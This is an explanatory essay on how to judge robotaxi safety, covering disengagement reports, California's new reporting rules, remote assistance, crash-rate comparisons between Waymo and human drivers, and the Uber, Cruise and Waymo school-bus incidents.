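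Some authors convert disengagement rates into accident rates anyway. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts a Waymo rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles into one potential accident per 750,000 to 3 million miles, which assumes an accident for every 12.5 to 50 disengagements. The ratio of 178 disengagements per accident would give 11 million miles, and the ratio of 1,289 would give 77 million. The paper compares its figure with the human accident rate, but the comparison isn't useful because the choice of ratio can change the result a hundredfold.

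There is somewhat better evidence that disengagements track a system's maturity. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Banerjee and colleagues found disengagements per mile fell as companies accumulated miles over three years, though not to the manufacturers' own targets. Boggs and colleagues likewise found that maturity affected how likely disengagements were. However, *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a later study in which automatic disengagements declined while manual ones stayed frequent. The cars were apparently getting better at avoiding failures they could detect, but this is little evidence of whether they were also making fewer mistakes they couldn't detect.

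Individual disengagements are still valuable to engineers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calls many of them near misses, which can help a company find and fix a flaw before it hurts anyone. Waymo said in 2017 that it built hundreds and sometimes thousands of simulated variations from each one. Its 2020 paper reported both actual contacts and the takeovers that, in simulation, would have led to contact if the driver had not intervened. Counting these contacts is a much better measure than the raw disengagement rate, provided the simulator predicts other road users' reactions well.

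### Who believed the figures

Waymo at first treated a falling disengagement rate as evidence that its cars were improving. In 2017 it presented a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles as a "four-fold improvement" that reflected more capable and mature technology. Waymo (2019) wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling varied situations, but that it wanted a wider range of evidence. A year later it said the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' capabilities.

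Waymo's miles per disengagement had risen another 20% by the time it criticized the measure, so it wasn't reacting to a bad result, though its lead over Cruise had shrunk to less than 1,000 miles. Cruise's figure had more than doubled when Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Both companies' criticisms were correct, and they would have been equally correct in 2017.

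Outsiders often used the figures while acknowledging their flaws. In 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Brad Templeton called them "a messy statistic" but judged that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability. Piekniewski, a critic of the industry, plotted them every year on his blog (2020) as flawed but "the only official numbers we get", and found a sudden jump by the Chinese company Baidu hard to believe. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in autonomous vehicles, thought some of the companies' objections to the reports were valid but others were disingenuous, because the companies were not adequately explaining each disengagement. The DMV said in 2020, and again in 2026, that the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

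### What California collects instead

The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 replace the annual disengagement report with several narrower ones. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and mixed actual failures with routine or precautionary takeovers. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, but the rule's text was narrower. The department and the companies therefore seem to have read the rule differently, which may be the best reason to replace it.

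Companies must now report:

- System failures: a malfunction or degradation stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and a test driver takes over in response.
- Immobilisations: a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot go on until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- Hard braking: the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
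- Total miles, and crashes in the federal format.

All of these except hard braking also apply to commercial service, which closes the largest gap in the old system. According to the State Assembly paper, the DMV previously learned of stranded robotaxis from social media and the news. Companies must now say how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. San Francisco's transport agency had supported immobilisation reports in joint comments with the city's police and fire departments (SFMTA, 2025).

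Hard braking and immobilisation are harder to exclude through a narrow definition than disengagements are, because sensor data or a tow can show whether they happened. They are still imperfect measures of safety, because braking hard to avoid a child is good driving and the rule doesn't cover streets with a 25 mph limit.

The new category of system failures may exclude some important takeovers. Suppose a car in working order misjudges a cyclist and the test driver swerves. The old rule clearly covered that takeover, since safety required it. Under the new rule, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The most informative events in Google's report were the 13 takeovers that prevented collisions, according to simulations, and some events like them might now go unreported.

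### Help from a distance

A robotaxi has no safety driver to take over, but it can still request help from remote staff. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, staff respond to the car's requests or send it instructions while its own system keeps driving. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance and is responsible for avoiding collisions.

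In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all seven, including Aurora (2026), replied by letter. According to Waymo's letter, a car that encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, sends a request, and software assigns it to an agent certified for that type of question. The agent may confirm what the car has detected or suggest a path around the obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. It checks any suggestion against its sensor data and can reject it. The exchange takes seconds, which is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

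Waymo said it had never used remote driving. It had a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

These letters settled some questions that had been open a month earlier. According to Zipper, the journalist Junko Yoshida complained in January that nobody seemed to know how many remote staff served how many robotaxis, where they worked or how companies hired them. Waymo wrote that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, and that they worked from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Signals took about 150 milliseconds one way to its American centres and 250 to those abroad.

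The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) emphasises that no company disclosed how often its cars received help. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen materially but treated the figures as a trade secret. May Mobility, a smaller operator, argued that such numbers were not comparable between companies and could mislead, as the industry had said about disengagements. Motional said that the share of its requests concerning unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to 6%, but this does not show the total number of requests.

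Waymo's staffing figures set only a loose limit on how often its cars request help. Seventy agents around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week. If every request took half a minute and the agents never paused, they could answer one for every 3 miles driven. If each agent handled one request an hour, they would answer one for every 340 miles. The figures rule out a person watching each car, but they are compatible with a car requesting help several times on a cross-town trip or about once a week.

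### Does the crash record already include the help?

Missy Cummings, a roboticist at George Mason, wrote that it is "not enough to claim your car is safe" without describing the "human babysitting" behind it. Waymo responded by citing an outside audit of its remote assistance. The audit covered good practice but not how often the cars need help.

A stronger reply is that Waymo's crash record already includes the effect of remote assistance, just as an airline's safety record includes the effect of air traffic control. The record counts any crash caused by an agent's bad advice and omits any that an agent's advice prevented. Waymo comes close to making this argument in its letter, where it calls the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding the system's performance and cites 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles.

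The reply is right for a passenger deciding whether to get in, because the passenger cares how often the whole service crashes, agents included. But Cummings has a point that a good record for cars with human help does not show how the cars would do with less of it. Waymo expects its staffing to change as requests per mile fall. If the agents have been preventing crashes, a fleet with fewer agents per car could do worse than its past record suggests, and nobody outside the company can estimate by how much.

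The companies answer that a car without help stops safely instead of crashing. If so, losing help leads to blocked lanes, which crash counts leave out. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes many incidents in which first responders had to contact remote staff or disable a stuck car themselves. Waymos also stalled across San Francisco during the city's blackout in December 2025. Cars have also failed at least once to refuse bad advice, despite the assurance that they would. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

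California's new rules leave most of this unmeasured. They set standards for remote staff, but a car that stops, gets an answer and drives on is not immobilised, so the company does not have to report it. Publishing the number of requests would help, but like disengagement counts, it would be an unreliable measure. Waymo's cars request advice even when they could confidently proceed, and a company could lower its count by making its cars proceed when uncertain. Data on what the cars do when no answer comes would be more useful. A company could withhold answers at random during tests with a safety driver aboard, then publish how often the car carried on correctly, stopped in a lane or made a dangerous move.

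## Crash rates compared with human drivers

A company can improve its disengagement figures by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, but vehicle damage and injuries are much harder to dispute. Federal rules also require companies to report their driverless cars' crashes, so crash rates have become the main evidence for robotaxis. Comparing these rates with those of human drivers is difficult, mostly because nobody keeps a complete record of human drivers' crashes.

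Teoh and two colleagues estimated that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas. A direct comparison of the raw figures misleadingly suggests the opposite. In the data they used, Waymo's cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. Those figures would mean that Waymo crashes 83% more often. Much of the argument over robotaxi safety concerns the steps that lead from the raw figures to the researchers' estimate.

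### Building the human benchmark

To build a human benchmark, researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the places where the robotaxis drive. They exclude freeway crashes and freeway miles because driverless Waymos did not drive on freeways in the years studied.

A citywide average is still too coarse a benchmark, because busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. If people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.4 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5.2. To adjust for this, Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the miles Waymo's cars drove there.

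The comparison must also use the same unit for both humans and robotaxis. Piper found that the argument about deaths mixed crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate makes the fleet look about 1.7 times worse than it is.

Differences in reporting thresholds distort the comparison most, especially for data from before June 2025, when companies had to report any contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Drivers in California and Texas don't have to report damage below $1,000 to the police. Researchers can read every report and discard the trivial ones, or count only crashes serious enough to be recorded for both autonomous vehicles and human drivers.

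NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. With that correction, Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Without it, Waymo has about 74% fewer. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit each of its cities.

The last choice is which crashes to count. Minor ones are plentiful but badly recorded, and serious ones are well recorded but rare. Waymo's dashboard covers 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026 and uses three main outcomes. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages, and the intervals allow only for chance:

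| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

### Police reports, insurance claims and ride-hailing records

Waymo's researchers first made this kind of comparison after 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. By 56.7 million miles, they had enough crashes to sort them into eleven types, and collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Both studies appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and the dashboard uses the same methods.

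Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo, which people make when they blame it for a crash, with those against human drivers from the same zip codes. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo faced nine property damage claims and two injury claims (Jang 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). Those are reductions of 88% and 92%, so human drivers would have faced about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. The injury estimate rests on only two claims, but its 95% interval still runs from a 71% to a 99% reduction.

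Claims data are also limited because insurers don't log every mile their customers drive. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) criticised an earlier version of the Swiss Re study, which covered 3.8 million miles, for estimating the human mileage and for combining San Francisco with Phoenix, where driving is very different.

Chen and Shladover, of the University of California, Berkeley, kept to San Francisco. They took Uber's 2020 trips as the human side, since Uber's drivers did much the same work on the same streets, and left out freeways:

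| Fleet in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Test cars with safety drivers, several companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

They judged the driverless samples too small for conclusions about safety. That is clearly right for Waymo, whose 14 crashes fit any true rate from about 8 to 24 per million miles. But Cruise's 44 crashes fit rates from 44 to 81, all far above Uber's, so chance can't explain that gap. Reporting rules might explain some of it, because Cruise had to report every contact and Uber's drivers did not. However, Waymo had the same reporting rule as Cruise and less than a quarter of its crash rate.

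Cruise had published a much more favorable comparison, claiming 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco over its first million driverless miles. Its benchmark came from a University of Michigan study that combined two sets of ride-hail data to estimate one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. That is four times the rate in Uber's reports. Chen and Shladover suspected that the Michigan researchers had counted some crashes twice, while Uber's drivers surely left some unreported. A 65% reduction from Michigan's figure is about 23 crashes per million miles, which would be 47% more than Uber's rate. The same driving could therefore count as much safer or noticeably more dangerous than a person's, depending on the estimate of human crashes.

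### Reading 977 crash reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund to reduce road losses, had no stake in Waymo's benchmark and built its own. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with Level 4 cars. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and contractors file duplicates, so the records covered 977 separate incidents.

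Three researchers then read the narratives. They excluded incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation switched off and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking-lot barrier coming down on the car, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the rest.

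They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 22% of the total. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. Only 25 of the 64 were a clear yes, and leaving out the maybes would have raised Waymo's reduction to 88%.

The coding is subjective, but only large errors would reverse the result. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of its 372 driverless incidents were worth reporting, more than three times as many as the researchers found. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes coded as worth reporting and 16% of those coded as not worth reporting, which suggests that the judgements were sensible. Jang later had a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to similar reports. It marked 27% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared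 with 22% in the original coding.

The results varied a good deal between cities:

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
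| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure is very weak evidence, because two crashes in that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's dashboard shows its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, but the institute found the smallest improvement of any city with a useful amount of data.

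Differences between the two human benchmarks explain most of that gap. The institute estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is higher by almost exactly the 47% it adds for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, it is still 3.6 times the institute's after that adjustment is removed. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city, but the institute's benchmark covered the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for the streets its cars drove on, though it depends much more on modelling.

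A pessimist can combine the least favourable parts of both by comparing Waymo's overall injury rate from the dashboard, 0.67 per million miles, with the institute's uncorrected human rate of 1.49. This gives a 55% reduction, or 47% in San Francisco alone. Someone who distrusts every adjustment Waymo makes therefore has reason to doubt the 82% reduction, but should still accept that injury crashes are down substantially.

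### What three serious crashes can settle

The count of three serious crashes is calculated from the dashboard, which shows that Waymo had 55 fewer than expected of human drivers, a reduction of 94.8%. The expected number is therefore 55 / 0.948, or about 58, which leaves 3 for Waymo.

Three crashes are consistent with a true average of 0.62 to 8.8, by the Poisson method used earlier for deaths. Compared with the 58 crashes expected at the human rate, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. A fleet that matched the human rate would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of three or fewer such crashes, so luck is not a serious explanation.

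A faulty benchmark is a more plausible explanation than chance, but the error would have to be huge. The 58 serious crashes expected at the human rate would have to be 6.6 times too high for the confidence interval to reach that rate. On the worst reading of the gap between the two injury benchmarks, Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes in San Francisco is 3.6 times too high. Correcting the San Francisco figure lowers the total expected from 58 to about 34, and the reduction is still 91%. Missing police reports can't explain the difference either, because about 40 crashes would have to have been omitted before chance became a plausible explanation again.

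The result establishes that Waymo's cars were in far fewer serious crashes than the average driver would have been on the same streets in the same years. Most serious crashes are not fatal, so the result doesn't establish how often the cars kill people. It applies to future software only if that software resembles the versions studied.

The engineer who began with a 20% belief that the cars crash less should now be limited only by her doubts about the method. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 20 that some hidden flaw would produce figures like these even if the cars were no safer than people. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed about 20, however many miles Waymo drives, so her belief can't rise above about 83%. A study with different weaknesses would change her belief more than another hundred million miles analysed in the same way, so the insurance claims and the institute's recount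 are more useful evidence than another dashboard update.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

Comparing the kinds of crashes robotaxis have, rather than the number, removes some of the doubt about benchmarks. This approach needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. Jang used a language model to sort the federal crash narratives into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison used 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which up to 576 involved driverless cars.

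Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as by turning left into oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between 19% and 56% of the human share. The evidence on turning crashes is weaker, because federal reports have no field for checking how the model coded them, and one of Jang's checks could not rule out that coding errors had produced the difference.

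Driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, whereas human drivers do each equally often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, though the interval just reaches no difference. This gives some evidence against the suspicion of some critics that robotaxis cause these crashes by braking without warning. On the dashboard, rear-end injury crashes are down 48%, compared with 96% for intersection crashes. Rear-end crashes now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, as one would expect if the cars have become good at avoiding crashes they would cause but can do less about those caused by other drivers.

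Jang also found that robotaxi tows in the federal data are a misleading sign of crash severity. Companies recorded 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Fleets tow any car that can't resume driving itself, so damage doesn't explain the difference. When every tow was counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but none remained when only tows of the other vehicle were counted.

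Rarer types of crash take more miles to measure. In the institute's data, Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one. The interval ran from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times it, so the 19% figure was too uncertain to count as a warning. The dashboard, with more than five times the mileage, shows 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

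### Empty cars, slow streets, new cars and company data

An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no better. About half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the others. Someone is injured in 28% of driverless cars' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes, and Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference.

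Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by the same 82%. This is a good answer, and a cruder check supports it. The magazine City Journal puts the share of Waymo's driving done empty at 42%, and Hubbard's later figure for California miles without a rider is 48%. If empty cars never injured anybody, an assumption too generous to the critics, Waymo's injury rate per million occupied miles would be about 1.2 using the 42% share and about 1.3 using Hubbard's figure. Those rates are 69% and 66% below the benchmark.

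Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo had none on roads with limits above 45 mph, where at least 20% of the human crashes happened. The human benchmark therefore still includes some fast roads, even though it excludes freeways. No source breaks down mileage by speed limit for Waymo or human drivers, so nobody can directly calculate their crash rates at each limit.

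The human crash rate on streets with a limit of 40 mph or less must be higher than 1.58 per million miles. People had about 351,000 crashes on streets known to have such limits, and dividing these by *all* 222 billion human miles, including those on faster streets, gives 1.58. Waymo's rate on all its roads was 1.28. The slow-street objection could shrink the 68% considerably, but a gap remains even when the human rate is understated in this way.

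Waymo's cars are recent models, while the human average includes old cars with bad brakes and no automatic braking. The Swiss Re study tested whether this mattered by comparing Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than the overall human average. Newer cars do have fewer claims against them, but the difference is far too small to explain Waymo's record.

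**Company data.** Waymo supplies the mileage for all of these studies, though no federal rule requires it to. The institute analyzes crashes independently but relies on Waymo's mileage to calculate crash rates. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the company would have to have reported more than three times its actual mileage to produce a 68% reduction. Waymo also files mileage with the California commission that oversees paid rides, so it would have had to give false figures to that regulator too.

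Crashes are harder for a company to hide because NHTSA requires the reports and can investigate gaps in them. Waymo also publishes the report numbers so that outsiders can look up each one. However, companies write the crash narratives themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 after reading the company's narrative. In 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the narrative didn't mention the airbag and the model classified the crash as not worth reporting. Judgments of blame based on these narratives are therefore likely to understate the robotaxi's fault. Injury and airbag counts mostly avoid this problem because companies must enter them in separate fields.

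Waymo's dashboard leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when one stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it. Waymo points out that police data also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, so the same rule applies to human drivers. The comparison would still miss harm if robotaxis caused more of these crashes than human drivers do, and nobody has published data comparing the two.

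### Compared with which human?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend using this average because it describes how people actually drive, but they add that a lower crash rate does not make a car "safe". A city that expects robotaxis to replace taxis might reasonably ask how robotaxis compare with professional drivers.

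In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo's cars with New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. They found that, per mile, Waymo's cars had 67% fewer injury crashes but 1.5 times as many crashes with a death or serious injury. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* called the city's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers 14 times safer than the average New York driver. News outlets then ran headlines about robotaxis killing and maiming more people than the cabs they would replace.

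The alarming figure compared three Waymo crashes in about 220 million miles nationwide with 16 crashes by New York's for-hire fleet in 1.75 billion miles. Miller (2026) pointed out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three was the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025, caused by a Tesla going 98 mph. The researchers' uncertainty intervals for the two rates overlapped, and they wrote that Waymo's true rate might be no worse than the fleet's.

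City Journal found a deeper error in the report, which defined serious injuries more narrowly for professional drivers than for the city as a whole. The for-hire figure covered only "critical" injuries, which threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability, while the citywide figure included fractures and concussions. As a result, the report counted about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal one citywide, but only 16 such crashes for professional drivers, 15 of them fatal. If professional drivers cause serious injuries and deaths in the same proportion as other New Yorkers, they had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate is about an eighth of theirs.

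The researchers retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to the editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). In their revised version, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The 87% reduction leaves about one eighth as many of these serious crashes, almost exactly City Journal's figure.

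The corrected figures are still not a fair comparison, because they set Waymo's driving in Phoenix, Los Angeles and other cities against professional driving in New York. Waymo had tested only eight cars in New York, all with a person behind the wheel. It objected to the original report for extrapolating from one place to another, and that objection applies equally to the corrected figures, which favour Waymo. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's early safety record as "encouraging" but recommends that companies publish comparisons with for-hire drivers before they get a licence. That seems reasonable, but Waymo says there is no public data on taxis and ride-hailing that would allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes, and the confusion in New York lends some support to that claim.

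### Why Waymo's record doesn't cover other companies

Chen and Shladover's San Francisco figures show that treating robotaxis as one technology can be misleading. Waymo and Cruise together had 58 driverless crashes in 1.72 million miles, or 34 per million. That rate is more than twice Waymo's and a little over half of Cruise's. A city official who judged Cruise by Waymo's record in 2023 would have greatly underestimated Cruise's crash rate on the same streets.

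The institute's later data point the same way. Teoh and colleagues coded 41 of the driverless crashes Cruise had before it stopped driverless operations in October 2023 as reportable, 32 of them in San Francisco. At the human rate, drivers would have 32 such crashes in about 13 million miles. The state filings Chen and Shladover used show 0.73 million miles for Cruise's passenger service up to August 2023. The filings may have left out some of Cruise's driving, but Cruise would match the human rate only if they had left out most of it.

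Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 10 reportable crashes in the same data, but it has not released the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Ten crashes over 1 million miles would be more than twice the average human rate in the study, and ten over 10 million would be 75% below it. None of the crashes happened in driverless operation, so even with the mileage, the rate would measure the cars and their human supervisors together.

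Tesla's record is just as hard to judge. According to a January 2026 headline from the electric-car site Electrek, linked in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis was three times the human rate, even with a monitor. If so, the cars might do worse without the monitor. But trivial contacts need to be removed from this raw ratio, as they were from Waymo's, which fell from 1.8 to 0.32. The distortion should be smaller for recent crashes because the reporting threshold has been stricter since June 2025. Outsiders don't have the detailed mileage they would need to repeat the institute's method on Tesla, so they can't confirm or dismiss the figure.

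IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the present reporting system "isn’t good enough" to monitor a large expansion. The institute wants NHTSA to make every company report its miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. Waymo supports fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

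Even Waymo's own record carries over only partly from one city to the next. When insurers price a new risk, they handle this problem with a credibility weight, which here is the share of an estimate that comes from a city's own history instead of the average across cities. Jang calculated these weights for Waymo from 648 crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. They ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so the pooled average counted for more than local experience in every city. For a city Waymo has not yet entered, the local share is zero, and the estimate depends entirely on how closely its streets resemble those of the other four. Jang tried to measure that resemblance from road layouts, pedestrian numbers and past crashes, and found that it would take about twelve cities to show whether this improves the predictions.

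## Single crashes, recalls and investigations

One more crash barely changes a rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles, so news of a single crash is weak evidence of how often autonomous cars crash. If Waymo had been in 184 injury crashes by June 2026 instead of 183, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still have been 82%. A fourth serious crash would have lowered its reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 93%.

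A single event can be enough for investigators to learn why a car behaved as it did, whether the company described the event truthfully and whether its repair worked. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one drives into a line of cones because of how its software ranks hazards, others will probably do the same in the same place.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

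The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited one second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

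Uber's safety driver was looking at her phone before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the in-car video that would have shown drivers using their phones.

Crash statistics had revealed none of this. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber, so other drivers appeared to be mostly at fault. The death itself added little statistical evidence, because one death in roughly 3 million test miles is consistent with any true rate from a third below the human rate to about 150 times it. The NTSB's findings were far more useful, because the one-second delay showed that the car could not be trusted to brake in an emergency.

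Some of those findings applied only to Uber. The delay was evidence only about Uber's cars, because other companies had written their own software. But the finding about the safety driver applied to every company that relied on a person to watch a system that usually works, because people get bored doing that.

Uber stopped testing after the crash, resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December, and sold the division to Aurora in December 2020. The division was also losing a lot of money, so the crash may not have been the only reason for the sale.

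### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic, a sensible response to a minor collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour.

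Chen and Shladover's figures show that Cruise already had a high crash rate, but crash counts did not record what its cars did after hitting someone, and could not have shown how Cruise would behave towards its regulators. The California DMV said that Cruise's staff had shown it a video ending at the car's first stop, and that it had learned from another agency that the car then dragged the person it hit. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm working for Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection, but had not told the officials about the dragging.

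On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were dangerous and that the company had misrepresented safety information. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, reports that Cruise had also left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators, and that the Justice Department charged it with providing a false record to impede the investigation. Cruise admitted responsibility, paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted three years of federal oversight. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, wound the company down.

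A company's dishonesty about one crash also weakens the evidence from its other crashes, because companies write the reports. The engineer in the earlier example thought a favourable crash comparison had a 50% chance of appearing if the cars were safer than people and a 10% chance if they weren't, so seeing one raised her confidence that they were safer from 20% to 56%. If she thought there was a 50% chance that the company was hiding enough to produce a favourable result half the time even when its cars weren't safer, the 10% would rise to 30%, and the same comparison would raise her confidence only to 29%. Cruise's omission should therefore have changed beliefs about its safety record far more than the extra crash did.

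### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Waymo and school buses in October 2025, after footage from Atlanta showed a robotaxi driving around a stopped bus. Austin's school district documented 19 times that Waymos illegally passed stopped buses during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

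In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, but the software let them leave too early, a problem that better cameras would not have solved. Waymo said it had completed a software update on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December.

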